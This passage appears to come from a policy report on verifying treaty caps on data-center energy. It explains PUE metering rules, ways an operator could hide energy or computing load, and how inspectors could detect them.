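Some data centers share a building with offices, laboratories or a factory. The whole-facility meter then also counts the electricity used by the rest of the building, and the operator will ask to deduct it. If the building draws 40 MW and the operator attributes 8 MW to offices that really use 3 MW, the data center appears to draw 32 MW when it draws 37 MW.

Under the ISO/IEC standard, an operator can calculate a data center's total energy use only if meters on all the shared systems separate it from the rest of the building's. Otherwise, the operator must report a partial PUE or a mixed-use PUE. A colocation operator may not deduct the energy used by corridors, conference rooms or tenants' offices that its customers share.

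The simplest rule for a treaty would be to allow deductions for other uses only if they have a separate sealed meter. Inspectors could also compare the claimed deduction with the floor area. If offices draw about 50 watts per square meter at peak, a claim of 8 MW implies 160,000 square meters of offices, which is easy to check against building plans. Meters on the racks avoid the question of shared cooling, but inspectors would have to check that there were no computers on the office floors.

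### A standard for honest operators

The PUE standard's rules on generation, cooling and shared buildings are good starting points, but they are written for operators who want an accurate answer. The operator states the data center's boundary and may base it on "spatial and logical considerations". A UPS reading may come from the front panel of a unit the operator controls. The authorities can ask for supporting evidence, including the total and IT energy, but the standard does not require an independent check of the meters.

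A figure that leaves out some of a facility's energy cannot be called a PUE (power usage effectiveness). This rule penalizes a company that wants to publish a low PUE, but a company under a facility cap might not care what the figure is called, and it would gain from any energy left out. A treaty would need a harsher rule, such as counting an unmetered generator at its full rated output all year.

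### Reading two meters together

Inspectors could meter both the whole facility and the IT load and check the ratio of facility power to IT power. It should stay within a range that depends on the cooling system and the weather, and it should never fall below 1 because overhead can't be negative. The table shows what the meters would read at the example site if the operator tried different methods, assuming the site's normal ratio is 1.30.

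| What the operator does | Substation meter | IT meters | Ratio | Real IT load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 130 MW | 100 MW | 1.30 | 100 MW |
| Adds a hidden 40 MW turbine and more metered computers | 129 MW | 130 MW | 0.99 | 130 MW |
| Runs 15 MW of computers on cooling circuits | 150 MW | 100 MW | 1.50 | 115 MW |
| Buys unmetered cooling and runs 18 MW of computers on cooling circuits | 130 MW | 100 MW | 1.30 | 118 MW |
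| Builds a separate hall with its own 40 MW turbine | 130 MW | 100 MW | 1.30 | 131 MW |

Comparing the site's metered intake with the computers' electricity use detects a hidden turbine most clearly. With 130 MW of computers, the site needs 169 MW, and the turbine supplies 40 MW of it. The substation meter shows 129 MW, which is within a 130 MW facility cap. But the computers appear to use more electricity than the whole site takes in, so some of the power must come from an unmetered source. Connecting computers to cooling circuits instead raises the ratio of site power to metered computing power, and a ratio of 1.50 would be suspicious on a mild day.

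In the fourth row, two tricks cancel out in their effect on the ratio. Buying cooling lowers the ratio from 1.30 to 1.10. The operator then connects 18 MW of computers to circuits that the IT meters don't cover. Their power and electrical losses add 20 MW to the substation reading, which brings the ratio back to 1.30. Both meters show the same figures as at the honest site, but the operator runs 18% more computing equipment. A heat meter on the chilled-water pipe or a search for computers on cooling circuits would reveal the trick.

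Neither meter would record the electricity used in a separate hall with its own turbine. Such a hall would defeat a facility cap and an IT cap equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Inspectors would need satellite images, air permits, gas records or a visit to find it.

The comparison is also poor at catching small changes. If the two meters are off by up to 2% in opposite directions, a true ratio of 1.30 can appear as anything from about 1.25 to 1.35. Moving power conversion and coolant pumps out of the racks would raise the true ratio to only 1.36. The ratio also changes with the weather, and at the Shanghai test site it varied from 1.23 to 1.43. Inspectors could reduce this variation by comparing readings taken at the same outdoor temperature, but they would need a trustworthy baseline, which they wouldn't have if the operator had been cheating since the site opened.
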